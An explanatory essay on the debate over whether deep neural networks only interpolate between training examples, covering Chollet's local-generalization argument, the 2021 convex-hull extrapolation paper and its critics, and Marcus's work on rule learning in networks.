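# Is deep learning just interpolation? The dispute over generalization beyond the training data

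## What it means to say that deep learning interpolates

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind today's image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Its programs, called neural networks, learn from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Researchers disagree about how far that learning applies beyond the examples. François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning software and the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, holds that a deep network only interpolates, meaning that it fills in between the cases in its training data and fails on anything really new. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reached a similar conclusion by asking whether networks learn rules at all. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun of Facebook's AI laboratory replied that networks working on data such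 as images almost never interpolate. Part of the dispute is over what "interpolate" means, so this section defines the word first.

### Networks, training and tests

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. The input, such as a picture or a sentence, first becomes a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The list then passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as replacing negative numbers with zero), and outputs a new list, called an embedding of the input. The last list is the network's answer. If the task is to identify the digit in a picture, for example, the answer could be ten scores, one for each digit.

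Training sets the weights. An engineer chooses a loss function, which gives a large number when the network's answers are bad, and runs examples through the network. The training program uses calculus to find a small change to each weight that would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. This procedure, called gradient descent, has to calculate slopes back through every layer, so every layer must be differentiable. As Chollet explains in his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, this forces the whole mapping from inputs to outputs to be smooth and continuous, so a small change in the input numbers produces a small change in the output numbers.

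Training examples come from a source with its own typical patterns and frequencies, called the training distribution. In an ordinary held-out test, the engineer sets aside part of the data before training and scores the network on it afterwards, so the inputs are new but come from the same source. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. If a network trains on sums of five-digit numbers, other five-digit sums make a held-out test and ten-digit sums make an out-of-distribution test. Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python* gives the example of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that classifies a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. Everyone in this dispute accepts that networks do well on held-out tests, but they disagree about why, and about out-of-distribution generalization.

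### The manifold hypothesis

That second question is reasonable because a network with enough weights can fit any training data. Chollet demonstrates this in *Deep Learning with Python* with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. He shuffles the labels, so that a picture of a 4 may be labeled 7 or 1, and trains a fairly small network on them. The training loss falls, but performance on other pictures does not improve at all, because the shuffled labels have no relation to the pictures. The ability to fit data therefore cannot explain why a network trained on the true labels reads new digits correctly.

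Chollet's explanation starts from the structure of the data. An MNIST picture is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, each with one of 256 shades of grey, so there are 256<sup>784</sup> possible pictures, a number with nearly 1,900 digits. Almost all of them look like static. The ones that look like digits occupy a tiny, structured part of the space. A handwritten 3 is still a 3 after a slight change, and any digit can be morphed into any other in small steps that still look like handwriting, with perhaps a few ambiguous shapes on the way. Mathematicians call such a region a manifold, a curved surface that looks flat from close up and has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The manifold hypothesis is that all natural data lie on such surfaces, known as latent manifolds. Chollet extends it to faces, voices and even natural language. On his account, gradient descent gradually bends the network's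 own smooth surface until it roughly matches the latent manifold, and the network can then handle a new digit by its position among known ones.

The manifold hypothesis is probably too simple as Chollet words it. *The Union of Manifolds Hypothesis* reports that the estimated dimension of image data varies from region to region, and proposes that such data lie on several disjoint manifolds. *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data* reports a problem even within single classes of natural images, where an indicator that should be close to 1 for data on a true manifold was much larger. Chollet writes in his textbook that a continuous path connects any two inputs on a manifold. If the data fall into separate pieces, no such path connects one piece to another. Interpolating between close neighbours may still work, though, and his account of digit recognition needs little more than that.

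### Three uses of one word

Interpolation, as taught in school, means estimating a curve's value between known points, such as at 1.5 from its values at 1 and 2. With hundreds of dimensions, "between" no longer has an obvious meaning.

Balestriero and colleagues define interpolation by the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training points. In a plane, a rubber band stretched around the points would trace the hull's edge. A new input inside the hull or on its edge counts as interpolation, and anything outside counts as extrapolation. Chollet means interpolation on the manifold, which is handling a new input by its place between known examples along the learned surface. In an October 2021 Twitter thread, he rejected the reading "linear interpolation in pixel space". He makes the same point in his textbook, where he explains that averaging two images of digits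 pixel by pixel usually doesn't produce a digit.

A circle illustrates the difference between these two senses. Suppose all natural data lie on a circle of radius 1, and the training examples include the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). A new point halfway along the arc, at about (0.71, 0.71), is between two known examples on the circle. But the convex hull of any finite set of points on a circle is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so the new point lies outside the hull, and adding more examples won't bring it inside unless one of them is an exact copy. The point (0.5, 0.5), like the averaged digits, is in the hull but off the circle. A network could therefore interpolate in Chollet's sense on every input it receives while extrapolating on every one in the sense of Balestriero and colleagues.

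Theorists also speak of an "interpolation regime", in which a model has zero error on its training data, like a curve drawn through every data point. The term describes how the model fits its training examples, not where new examples fall relative to them. A network that memorizes shuffled labels can reach this regime without generalizing at all. Balestriero and colleagues expressly exclude this usage, and it plays no part in the dispute.

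### Chollet's argument

Chollet made the argument summarized below in May 2017, in the Keras Blog post *The limitations of deep learning*, and has kept its main points in the current edition of his textbook.

1. A deep network is a chain of simple, continuous geometric transformations from one space of points to another.
2. Training fits that mapping point by point, so it is reliable only where the examples are dense.
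3. Many tasks, such as sorting a list or adding two numbers, are discrete programs, with no smooth path from one case to the next.
4. So a deep network generalizes locally, to inputs close to its training examples, and fails further out.

Addition shows what Chollet means by a discrete program. Adding 1 to 9,999,999,998 changes one digit, but adding 1 to 9,999,999,999 changes every digit, so the answer to the first problem is little help in guessing the second unless one knows about carrying. Chollet predicts in his textbook that a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained on hundreds of thousands of sums will reach very high accuracy but never quite 100%, because it interpolates and has no exact procedure. In 2017 he also made larger forecasts from this argument. One of them, that programming would stay out of reach however much data was used, now looks wrong.

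He applies the same picture to large language models. In his account, training leaves a model with millions of small text-processing programs, and a prompt works as an address. When asked how to sort a list in Python "like a pirate", the model retrieves a fact and a style. A slightly different prompt leads to a nearby spot. Without help, the model cannot build a new program for a task with no equivalent in its training data. When asked whether ten kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers weighs more, early versions of ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same, which is the right answer to the familiar trick question about one kilo of each.

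Chollet calls this local generalization and contrasts it with the extreme generalization of people, who need little or no new data to adapt to situations unlike any they have met. The textbook puts broad generalization in between, meaning the ability to handle unforeseen situations within a single domain, as a robot would if it could make coffee in any kitchen. In his usual example, a moon landing, a deep network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn the right settings, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few tries. The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, since it leaves out the centuries of observation behind the physics. But the difference is real, because a law of motion covers launches unlike any earlier one, which even a well-smoothed table of past launches can't do.

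To test the claim that deep learning generalizes only locally, an experimenter must control the training data and decide in advance what counts as far from it. Nobody can measure how far a new question lies from a training set the size of the web, so when a model succeeds, a defender of the claim can always answer that the question was closer than it looked.

### Does continuity rule out algorithms?

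The step from "continuous function" to "cannot represent an algorithm" does not hold as it stands. Continuity forbids a jump between inputs that lie arbitrarily close together. Digits do not lie arbitrarily close together. Take the carry in column addition, and let *s* be the sum of the two digits in a column plus any carry coming in, so that *s* is a whole number from 0 to 19. The outgoing carry should be 0 up to 9 and 1 from 10 on. This function delivers it:

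$$c(s) = \max(0,\, s-9) - \max(0,\, s-10)$$

The function is continuous everywhere. It rises from 0 to 1 between 9 and 10, where no actual sum falls, so it is exact on every case that can occur. It is built from the same operations that network layers perform.

People have built whole networks this way. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. Entries must reach at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 held-out pairs and use no addition-specific code outside the network. The smallest entry with hand-set weights has ten parameters and makes no errors on the test. Such an entry proves that the architecture can represent addition, but doesn't show whether training would find such a solution.

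Chollet does not really deny this. He writes that "most programs" cannot be expressed as deep learning models, but then explains that either no network of practical size exists for the task or, if one does, training may not find it. This claim is weaker than the slogan and easier to defend. According to the textbook, one can embed discrete programs in continuous manifolds "to an extent", much as one can run a polynomial through any set of points. In an interview excerpt, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he goes further and says that a network can in theory solve any problem, though very inefficiently.

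Ten digits is a fixed length, though, and a real algorithm works at any length. Here the theory is more interesting than either side's slogans. A system is Turing-complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it can run any computer program. As *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) recounts, Siegelmann and Sontag proved this of recurrent networks in 1992, and Pérez and colleagues did so for a type of transformer in 2021. The transformer proofs let the network write out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, and read them back. That matters for Chollet's premise about continuity, because at each step the system picks one symbol, and picking is a jump: a minute change in the scores can flip the choice. Each pass through the network is continuous and the loop as a whole is not. (Chollet counts reasoning of this kind as test-time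 adaptation, where a system works something out while solving the task, and he regards it as a departure from classic deep learning.)

The closest thing to a proof of Chollet's step comes from *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It shows that changing one symbol in an input of length *n* changes the output of a fixed transformer with *L* layers by at most a constant times (ln *n*)<sup>*L*−1</sup>/*n*. This is because attention averages over the input, so each symbol counts for less as the input grows. But changing one digit changes a sum of any length, so no fixed transformer can do arithmetic at every length with a fixed margin of confidence, even with chain of thought. This limit depends on how the transformer is built and used. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) had already proved that transformers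 are Turing-complete if their attention scores grow with the logarithm of the input length, which lets one symbol keep its weight. Qiao and colleagues also show that transformers working in a loop with a memory and simple tools are Turing-complete.

Most of Chollet's case now rests on the separate question of what training will find. Jiang and colleagues offer a guarantee for any task that a certain simple counting language can express. A learner given every input up to some sufficient length, with the intermediate steps worked out, ends up with a transformer that is correct at all lengths. But their learner is an idealized procedure that favours small, simple transformers, and gradient descent may not behave like it. They also trained real transformers on tasks such as recognizing prime numbers and report that the models generalized to longer inputs.

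Addition offers a direct test of the textbook's prediction of permanent small errors. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) trained a transformer with 57 learned parameters, starting from random values, and it got all 10,010 test sums right. Early in training, the network got at least half of the individual digits right but almost no complete answers. Then, within a few thousand steps, the share of complete answers it got right jumped from zero to over 90%. A network that was gradually storing more examples ought not to improve so suddenly, and 57 parameters could not hold a large enough table of examples. The prediction looks wrong, at least for this task.

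Yet the same work partly supports Chollet. Long chains of carries are very rare among random sums, and an earlier training recipe succeeded on only about one random start in ten. When Zarechnev packed the early training with carry-heavy sums, all three random starts succeeded, on networks of almost the same size. The networks could represent the solution in both cases, but whether training found it depended on how densely the examples covered the hard cases.

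So the premise about dense sampling survives, but it must specify the space in which the samples are dense. There are 10<sup>20</sup> pairs of ten-digit numbers, and no training run covers more than a tiny fraction of them. But adding a single column involves only 200 cases (ten digits, times ten digits, times carry or no carry), and any training run covers those many times over. A network that has learned to add column by column is interpolating among those few cases, and it should be right even on sums that, taken whole, resemble nothing in its training data. The obvious check would be to test it on longer numbers. Chollet expects failure there, and writes in his textbook that a network trained to sort five numbers needs complete retraining to sort ten. Zarechnev's network can't be tested this way because it accepts at most ten digits in each number.

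## The 2021 reply that high-dimensional learning is always extrapolation

The convex hull, by which Balestriero and colleagues define interpolation, consists of all the weighted averages of the training points. A point *x* is in the hull of the training points *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>N</sub> if there are weights *λ* for which

$$x = \lambda_1 x_1 + \dots + \lambda_N x_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_N = 1$$

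A computer can search for such weights directly, so nobody has to construct the hull itself, which would be hopeless in hundreds of dimensions.

They use this definition to dispute the common belief that an algorithm performs worse as it moves from interpolation to extrapolation. They argue that current models are already extrapolating, because a new input almost never lies in the hull once the data have more than about 100 dimensions. They also argue that extrapolating in this sense is no sign that a model will generalize badly, since these same models perform well and sometimes better than people.

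The geometry behind this was already known. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which proposes a way to train networks to withstand changes in their data, gives the same definition in an appendix. It adds that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the test examples come from the training distribution, and credits the point to a 2009 statistics textbook. This is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outer 5% of the radius contains 99.4% of the volume. Training points therefore sit near the surface, while weighted averages of them tend to fall further in, where hardly any new points land.

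### A misquoted theorem

The paper's Theorem 1 concerns *N* training points that fall at random, uniformly, in a ball of *d* dimensions. It puts the dividing line at

$$N = \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

If the number of points is below a threshold, the chance that a new point lies in their convex hull goes to 0 as *d* grows. Above the threshold, the chance goes to 1. For *d* = 100, the threshold is 2<sup>50</sup>/100, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> points.

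The theorem is correct about fewer points but not about more. It cites *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (Bárány and Füredi, 1988), but the threshold in that paper is for a different event, in which every one of the *N* points is a corner of the hull. A single interior point among trillions is enough to prevent that event, yet it is very weak evidence of where the next point will land.

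A short argument bounds the chance that a new point *y* is in the hull. If it is, then *y* is a weighted average of training points. At least one training point must then reach as far in the direction of *y* as *y* does, because if all of them fell short, so would their average. This puts *y* inside a smaller ball, whose diameter runs from the centre of the big ball to that training point. The smaller ball has at most half the radius of the big one, and so at most 1/2<sup>*d*</sup> of its volume. There are *N* such balls, one per training point, so together they fill at most *N*/2<sup>*d*</sup> of the big ball. With *d* = 100 and 1.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> training points, a new point has less than one chance in 10<sup>17</sup> of being in the hull. The same bound, applied to the training points, gives at most one chance in 10,000 that any of them lies inside the hull of the others.

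Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, give the correct threshold for Theorem 1. If *N* grows like (*d*/2*c*)<sup>*d*/2</sup> for some constant *c*, the chance that a new point lies in the hull tends to *e*<sup>−*c*</sup>. For *d* = 100, this limiting formula gives an even chance at roughly 10<sup>93</sup> points, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The mistake in Theorem 1 therefore makes the 2021 argument look weaker than it is.

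The ball is an extreme case, though. Bonnet and colleagues also cite an older result in which the training points are random corners of a cube and the new point can be anywhere in the cube. The threshold there is about 1.21<sup>*d*</sup>, which for *d* = 100 is only about 240 million points. No theorem of this kind settles what happens with photographs, so the experiments matter more.

### Curves, pixels and embeddings

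Balestriero and colleagues began with artificial data, so that they could set its dimensions. When the points formed a bell-shaped cloud filling all *d* dimensions, the amount of training data needed for a fixed chance of interpolation grew exponentially with *d*. When they confined the cloud to a flat four-dimensional slice, enlarging the space around it did not change the amount needed. They then put the data on a single curve winding through *d* dimensions. The amount needed again grew exponentially with *d*, even though a curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, meaning that one number is enough to locate a point on it. The amount depends instead on the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds all the data, which is large for a curve that bends in many directions.

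"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" anticipates the objection that learning could still be interpolation if the manifold hypothesis holds. Images may well lie on a surface with few dimensions, but if that surface is strongly curved, new images will still fall outside the convex hull of the training data.

The tests on real images used MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. The researchers kept either a central patch of each picture or a blurred, shrunken copy, and counted how many test images lay in the hull of the training images. The share fell exponentially with the number of values kept and became negligible long before that number reached the size of a whole picture. The largest patches had 147 values, 19% of an MNIST picture and less than 1% of an ImageNet one. If a patch is outside the hull, the whole picture is too, because weights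 that reproduce a whole picture also reproduce every part of it.

An obvious objection is that networks interpolate between embeddings rather than pixels. "Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" tested this with ResNet18, an 18-layer image-recognition network that turns each picture into 512 numbers. The test used random subsets of those numbers and counted how many test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images. With a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, 90% of ImageNet test images were in the hull at 10 dimensions, 26% at 20 and 1% at 30. Using all 512 could only lower the figure. Training did not raise it either, since replacing the network with a random linear mapping left 22% of the images in the hull at 30 dimensions.

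They also warn against reading too much into the two-dimensional plots that researchers often make of embeddings. They took all the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which is in the hull of the others, and applied eight standard methods for reducing data to two dimensions. All eight lost this property, so the corners appeared to lie among one another in the plots. These methods mostly try to keep neighbours together, which they can do without preserving the hull at all.

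### Why Chollet's claim survives

These results don't show that a model does more than fill in between its training examples, as the circle from the previous section illustrates. If 100 training points are spaced evenly around it, and the correct answer at each point is its height above the centre, a new point on the circle halfway between two neighbours is outside the hull by about 0.0005. A program that just averages the answers at the two neighbours has an error of at most 0.0005, which shrinks towards zero with more training points. By the 2021 definition this program extrapolates every time, although it only fills in between examples.

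The same goes for real images. A program could store every training picture and give each new picture the label of the closest stored one. Chollet's description of deep learning would fit this program better than it fits any network. Yet on the pixel counts above, the program would also be extrapolating on practically every test image, because hull membership depends on where the data lie, not on the model. Since the result holds equally for this program, it can't show that networks do more than interpolate in Chollet's sense.

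The paper does refute the more literal idea that networks succeed because new inputs, whether as pixels or as embeddings, fall inside the convex hull of the training inputs. Theories of generalization that rest on this idea need another foundation. The paper also shows that hull membership doesn't work as a warning sign in image recognition. If every test image lies outside the hull, hull membership can't distinguish the images a network gets right from the ones it gets wrong.

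But it doesn't follow that networks cope well far from their training data. The handwritten 3 that a network reads correctly and the leopard-print sofa that it calls a leopard are presumably both outside the hull. The phrase "always amounts to extrapolation" in the paper's title makes it easy to confuse the claim about the hull with a claim about how well networks perform far from their data, but the evidence supports only the first.

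### How far outside, and does it matter?

How far an image lies outside the hull also matters. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, measured this distance for CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR. Every test image was outside the hull of the training images, by between 1% and 27% of the hull's diameter, with an average of 10%.

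They argue that this distance is not negligible. For each test image, they found the closest point on the hull, which is the nearest picture one can make by blending training pictures. They then gave these blends to a network that classified over 90% of the original images correctly, and its accuracy fell to 33%. The network therefore needs information that lies outside the hull. This is good evidence against treating the hull result as a technicality, but it isn't evidence against Chollet. The blends look vague, and people would also struggle to recognize many of them. Chollet's account predicts this, since the blends, like averaged digits, lie off the manifold.

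Yousefzadeh and Mollick hold that networks extrapolate, but only "within the specific scope defined by the training data". X-rays and handwritten digits also lie outside the hull of CIFAR-10, and nobody expects a network trained on CIFAR-10 to classify them. They borrow the idea from psychology, where researchers routinely study extrapolation as part of learning. For instance, researchers show people some inputs and outputs of a function, then ask for outputs beyond the range they have seen. The framework seems sensible, but it depends heavily on the word "scope", which they don't define mathematically. If it means the region near the surface on which natural pictures lie, their view is hard to distinguish from Chollet's.

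They also make a comparison with a credit risk data set on which deep networks have no advantage over simple models. Only 54% of its test cases were outside the hull, by an average of 1.5% of the diameter. Perhaps deep learning is more useful when more extrapolation is needed, but two data sets are not enough to tell, and photographs differ from credit records in many other ways.

With data of this simpler kind, knowing whether a point lies inside the hull helps somewhat in predicting how well a model will classify it. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, tested three standard classifiers, none of them a deep network, on 109 mostly small data sets. All three did somewhat better inside the hull than outside. The best, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), scored 0.88 inside and 0.82 outside on a scale where 1 is perfect. But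 points outside the hull also tend to be further from the training data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the hull from that of distance. Barbiero and colleagues suspected this, and noted that a point just outside the hull but near known cases could be easier to classify than one inside it in a sparse region.

### Closeness to the training data

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested the two factors against each other and looked for a space in which the test data lie inside the hull. Yousefzadeh and Mollick had called such a space imaginary, after finding test images outside the hull even in the 64 numbers of a trained network's last hidden layer. Bonnasse-Gahot replies that those 64 numbers are the wrong space to test. A layer's many numbers may trace out a curved surface that needs only a few coordinates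 of its own, just as a point on a circle needs two coordinates on paper but only one, the angle, along the circle.

He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with a last hidden layer of 128 numbers. To find the surface's coordinates, he used an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress its input into a narrow middle layer and then rebuild it. He made the middle layer 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers wide, fed the rebuilt 128 numbers back into the original network, and checked whether it classified as well as before. Eight numbers were enough, and sometimes four were. In spaces that small, nearly all the test images lay in the hull of the training images. The more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions. He concludes that these networks interpolate by the 2021 definition.

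That conclusion needs a qualification, because almost any data will mostly fall inside the hull in four to eight dimensions. In the ResNet18 test, 90% of ImageNet images did so with ten coordinates picked at random. Bonnasse-Gahot's finding is stronger because classification still worked with the few dimensions he kept, so they held the information that mattered. This may depend partly on the task. The last hidden layer needs little information to tell ten classes apart, but a network with a thousand classes, or one that writes text, might need far more dimensions.

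His comparison of hull and distance is more informative. With 16 numbers in the middle layer, about half the test images were inside the hull and half were outside, so he could test whether hull membership or distance to the nearest training example better predicts a correct answer. He fitted a statistical model to both at once, and distance accounted for most of the predictive power. Images close to a training example were usually classified correctly whether or not they were in the hull, and images far from any example were more often misclassified, even inside it. The effect of the hull itself was inconsistent across set-ups. For some measures of distance, one combination of network and data didn't follow the pattern, but those networks were poor classifiers.

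Distance should do better for two reasons. A hull can contain large empty regions, where a new point lies between training points but isn't near any of them. The hull also has a sharp edge, and a smooth function doesn't suddenly go wrong just outside it. Bonnasse-Gahot takes his results as support for Chollet's picture of local generalization, and they do support it for small image classifiers. But they come from ordinary held-out tests, so they can't show what happens when a network has learned a procedure such as column addition.

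### The search for a better definition

Balestriero and colleagues end by hoping for "better suited geometrical definitions" of interpolation and extrapolation that correspond to generalization. Several works from 2025 and 2026 bear on this, but none has become standard.

*Deep Manifold Part 2* (2025) proposes dropping the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation. It argues that in high dimensions both become "manifold traversal", and that the boundary between them fades as training data cover more fields. This describes the hull problem fairly, but a term that applies to every prediction doesn't help identify which predictions will fail. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) keeps both older senses of interpolation and concludes that both sides are probably right. In its view, most predictions fall outside the hull but are close to interpolation on the manifold,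 and networks are likely to do poorly beyond the manifold. That seems the fairest reading of the image experiments.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) makes a more specific proposal, which measures similarity by how a small change to each weight would alter the network's output. Two inputs are alike if the same changes matter for both. Extrapolation should then fail when a new input depends on combinations of weights that the training data never exercised. In a test on MNIST, the digits used in training formed separate groups by this measure, while the unseen digits 5 to 9 stayed mixed together. Even 7 did not form its own group, though it looks like 1, which was in the training data. Unlike the hull, this measure changes as the network learns, so it could in principle distinguish a network from a lookup table with the same data.

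*Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) bounds a model's error on a given test set by comparing that set geometrically with the training set, without assuming that both come from the same distribution. Such a bound would suit this dispute well because out-of-distribution tests violate that assumption.

All of these definitions depend on the data or the network. *Into the danger zone* (2026) instead examines what the function being learned must be like for extrapolation to work, and how far it can then go. Its guarantees cover holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in one small region determine their values elsewhere. If such a function also varies more and more gently along its later coordinates, extra dimensions enlarge the region beyond the training data where extrapolation is safe. Few people would expect the rule for telling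 cats from dogs to meet these conditions. More generally, though, two tasks can have the same training and test inputs and still differ greatly in how far anyone could extrapolate, because one follows a simple rule and the other does not.

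## Whether neural networks learn rules that hold beyond their examples

A learner can use a simple rule to extrapolate only if it finds the rule. Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that a neural network can get every example of a rule right without finding the rule itself. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) starts from how freely people extend patterns. Anyone who hears that Mr. Bfltspk has a child can guess the child's surname. Someone who sees W X H become H X W will turn S O C into C O S, and can do the same with squiggles that aren't letters. In these cases, each new input has its own new output, so sorting the input into a familiar category doesn't help.

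Marcus concluded that the mind uses variables. A variable is a placeholder, like the x in "an x is an x", and an operation such as copying works on whatever fills the placeholder, whether or not the system has encountered it before. He argued against "eliminative" connectionists, who hoped to replace such rules with networks in theories of the mind. He accepted that a network could be built to implement variables, but claimed that the usual networks, trained example by example, would not learn to do so.

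### The copying experiment

The best-known evidence comes from a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, which Marcus trained to copy ten-digit binary numbers. It copied all 1,024 numbers when he trained it on all of them, but when he trained it only on the even numbers, which end in 0, it failed on the odd ones because it still gave 0 as the last digit. In a four-digit version, for example, 7 (0111) would come out as 6 (0110). Adding hidden units or layers and changing the learning rate did not help.

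The reason lies in backpropagation, the procedure that works out the weight changes for gradient descent. After each example, the weight on the connection from a hidden unit to an output unit changes by

$$\Delta w = \eta \, a \, (t - o)\, o\,(1 - o)$$

where *η* is the learning rate, *a* is the activity of the hidden unit, *t* is the correct output and *o* is the actual one. For the last digit *t* is always 0, so training pushes that output towards 0 whatever the input. The formula contains nothing about the other nine outputs, so their success at copying does not carry over. The weights leading out of the last input don't change either. The change to any weight is proportional to the activity of the unit it comes from, and the last input is always 0, so those weights keep their random starting values.

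Marcus also trained a network to copy all the numbers, including odd ones, and then taught it to reverse strings using only even numbers. The network did not extend reversal to the odd numbers, even though it had already seen their final digit in the copying task.

*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) gives a smaller version of this failure that can be compared with the geometry of the previous section. A network trained to copy 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100 typically copies 1110 correctly but turns 0011 into 0010. The difference is that the training examples include both values of each of the first three digits but only 0 for the last. Neither the convex hull nor distance explains the difference, because both new inputs, as corners of a cube, lie outside the hull, and each is one digit away from a training example.

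Marcus defines an input as inside the "training space" if every one of its feature values appeared somewhere in training. He informally calls generalization inside that space interpolation and generalization outside it extrapolation. Chollet describes networks that fail far from their training data, and Marcus's distinction adds that a network can also fail close to that data, when an input differs from it in a direction in which the data never varied.

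### Do the examples determine the rule?

The training examples, all even numbers, fit "copy every number" and "copy even numbers and subtract 1 from odd ones" equally well, and the network's answers follow the second rule. Marcus concedes that this is "a perfectly reasonable induction", but he objects that people make a different one, as adults consistently did when he informally tried the problem on them.

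People who see a row of digits assume that what holds for one position holds for the others. Marcus's network has no information to support that assumption, because every input connects to every hidden unit and nothing marks two inputs as the same kind of thing. If he had scrambled the order of the digits in the same way in every example, the network would have learned just as well. *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) recounts that researchers who took up the problem treated it as one of inductive bias, meaning whatever inclines a learner towards one rule over another that fits the data equally well.

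Defenders of network models made a related reply in 1999 about a different experiment. Marcus and his colleagues had found that seven-month-old infants who heard patterns such as "la ta ta" could recognize the same pattern in entirely new syllables. The defenders agreed that a network can generalize only if new items activate some of the same units as old ones, but argued that this overlap can arise in internal layers the network has learned rather than in the raw input. Suppose an infant's hearing already registers whether each syllable repeats the one before. "La ta ta" and every new string with that pattern then become "different, same". Simple statistics over those two labels would be enough to recognize the pattern, without a rule about variables.

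Marcus had anticipated part of this. He wrote that if a network succeeds only because someone chose its input code carefully, the success is due to the code rather than the network. This objection is fair when a researcher picks the code by hand, but much less so when the network learns the code from earlier experience. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) found that the choice of code matters when networks learn to tell whether two items are identical. Networks with one input unit per item could not generalize outside the training set at all, while those that represented each item as a pattern spread over several units partly could.

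A bigger change is to reuse the same weights at every position. One small network that slides along the string would apply what it learned from the first nine digits to the tenth. Marcus considered this design and called it a symbolic program in disguise, one that repeats "copy bit X" until the string runs out. Transformers reuse their weights in this way, so his proof, which assumes that each connection learns separately, doesn't apply to them as it stands. Current language models also build unfamiliar words out of familiar fragments, so "blicket" doesn't require an untrained unit.

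### What plain networks do far from their data

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) studies how plain ReLU networks behave far out along a numerical scale, which binary digits can't show. The only nonlinear step in these networks is to replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces, like a folded sheet of paper, with a finite number of folds. Far enough out in any direction there are no more folds, and the prediction follows a straight line. The main theorem is that, in two-layer networks trained by gradient descent, this happens soon after the training data end.

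Suppose a network learns *y* = *x*² from values of *x* between 0 and 2. The curve's slope at 2 is 4, and a network that continued at that slope would predict 36 at *x* = 10, where the correct value is 100. More examples between 0 and 2 would not fix this. If the true function is a straight line, though, the network can continue it correctly, and *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* reports that networks did so under many training settings.

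Copying is a straight-line function, *y* = *x*. A ReLU network that receives the whole number as a single input should therefore be able to copy odd numbers, and numbers larger than any it has seen. The ten-digit version fails because data that never vary in one direction can't fix the slope in that direction. So the same rule can be easy or impossible to extend depending on how the numbers are written. (Marcus, predictably, regarded a single unit that passes on its value as another symbolic copy instruction.)

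The theorem also suggests when graph networks should extrapolate correctly. These work on points joined by links, such as towns joined by roads, and each point repeatedly combines messages from its neighbours. To find the shortest route from a starting town, each town *u* can update its distance by

$$d(u) = \min_{v}\,\big[\,d(v) + \text{length}(v,u)\,\big]$$

where *v* runs over the neighbouring towns. A network that only adds up its neighbours' messages needs a complicated workaround to find the smallest. If the designer builds in the minimum, the network only has to learn the addition, which is linear, and it can then be right about larger maps with longer roads. The general condition is that the architecture or the input code must already supply the nonlinear part of the problem.

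This result is about small networks and doesn't transfer directly to transformers, because their attention step isn't made of flat pieces. But the later guarantee by Jiang and colleagues for transformers on longer inputs has a similar condition, since it covers only tasks that a particular counting language can express. In both cases, extrapolation depends on whether the task matches the operations that the architecture makes easy.

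### The case for hybrids

Marcus wants that match to come from symbols. A computer's copy instruction works even on strings the machine has never processed, because an engineer defined it for all strings. Such operations don't learn by themselves, whereas networks learn well from large amounts of data, so Marcus favours hybrids of the two. One of his examples is the Go program AlphaGo, which uses networks to judge positions and a conventional search to explore possible moves. The networks alone play worse. AlphaGo is good evidence that hybrids are useful, but people wrote its search procedure, so it doesn't show how a system could learn abstractions for itself.

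His oldest example is the English past tense. He and Steven Pinker proposed that a rule adds *-ed* to any regular verb, while a separate network-like memory stores exceptions such as *sing* and *sang*. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, ask whether a single network could do both jobs. Their training examples are random points. A rule labels most of the points by which side of a hidden plane they fall on. Coin flips label the rest, which are the "facts". The training data doesn't mark which labels are which, but after training the learner must apply the rule to new points and recall the coin flips.

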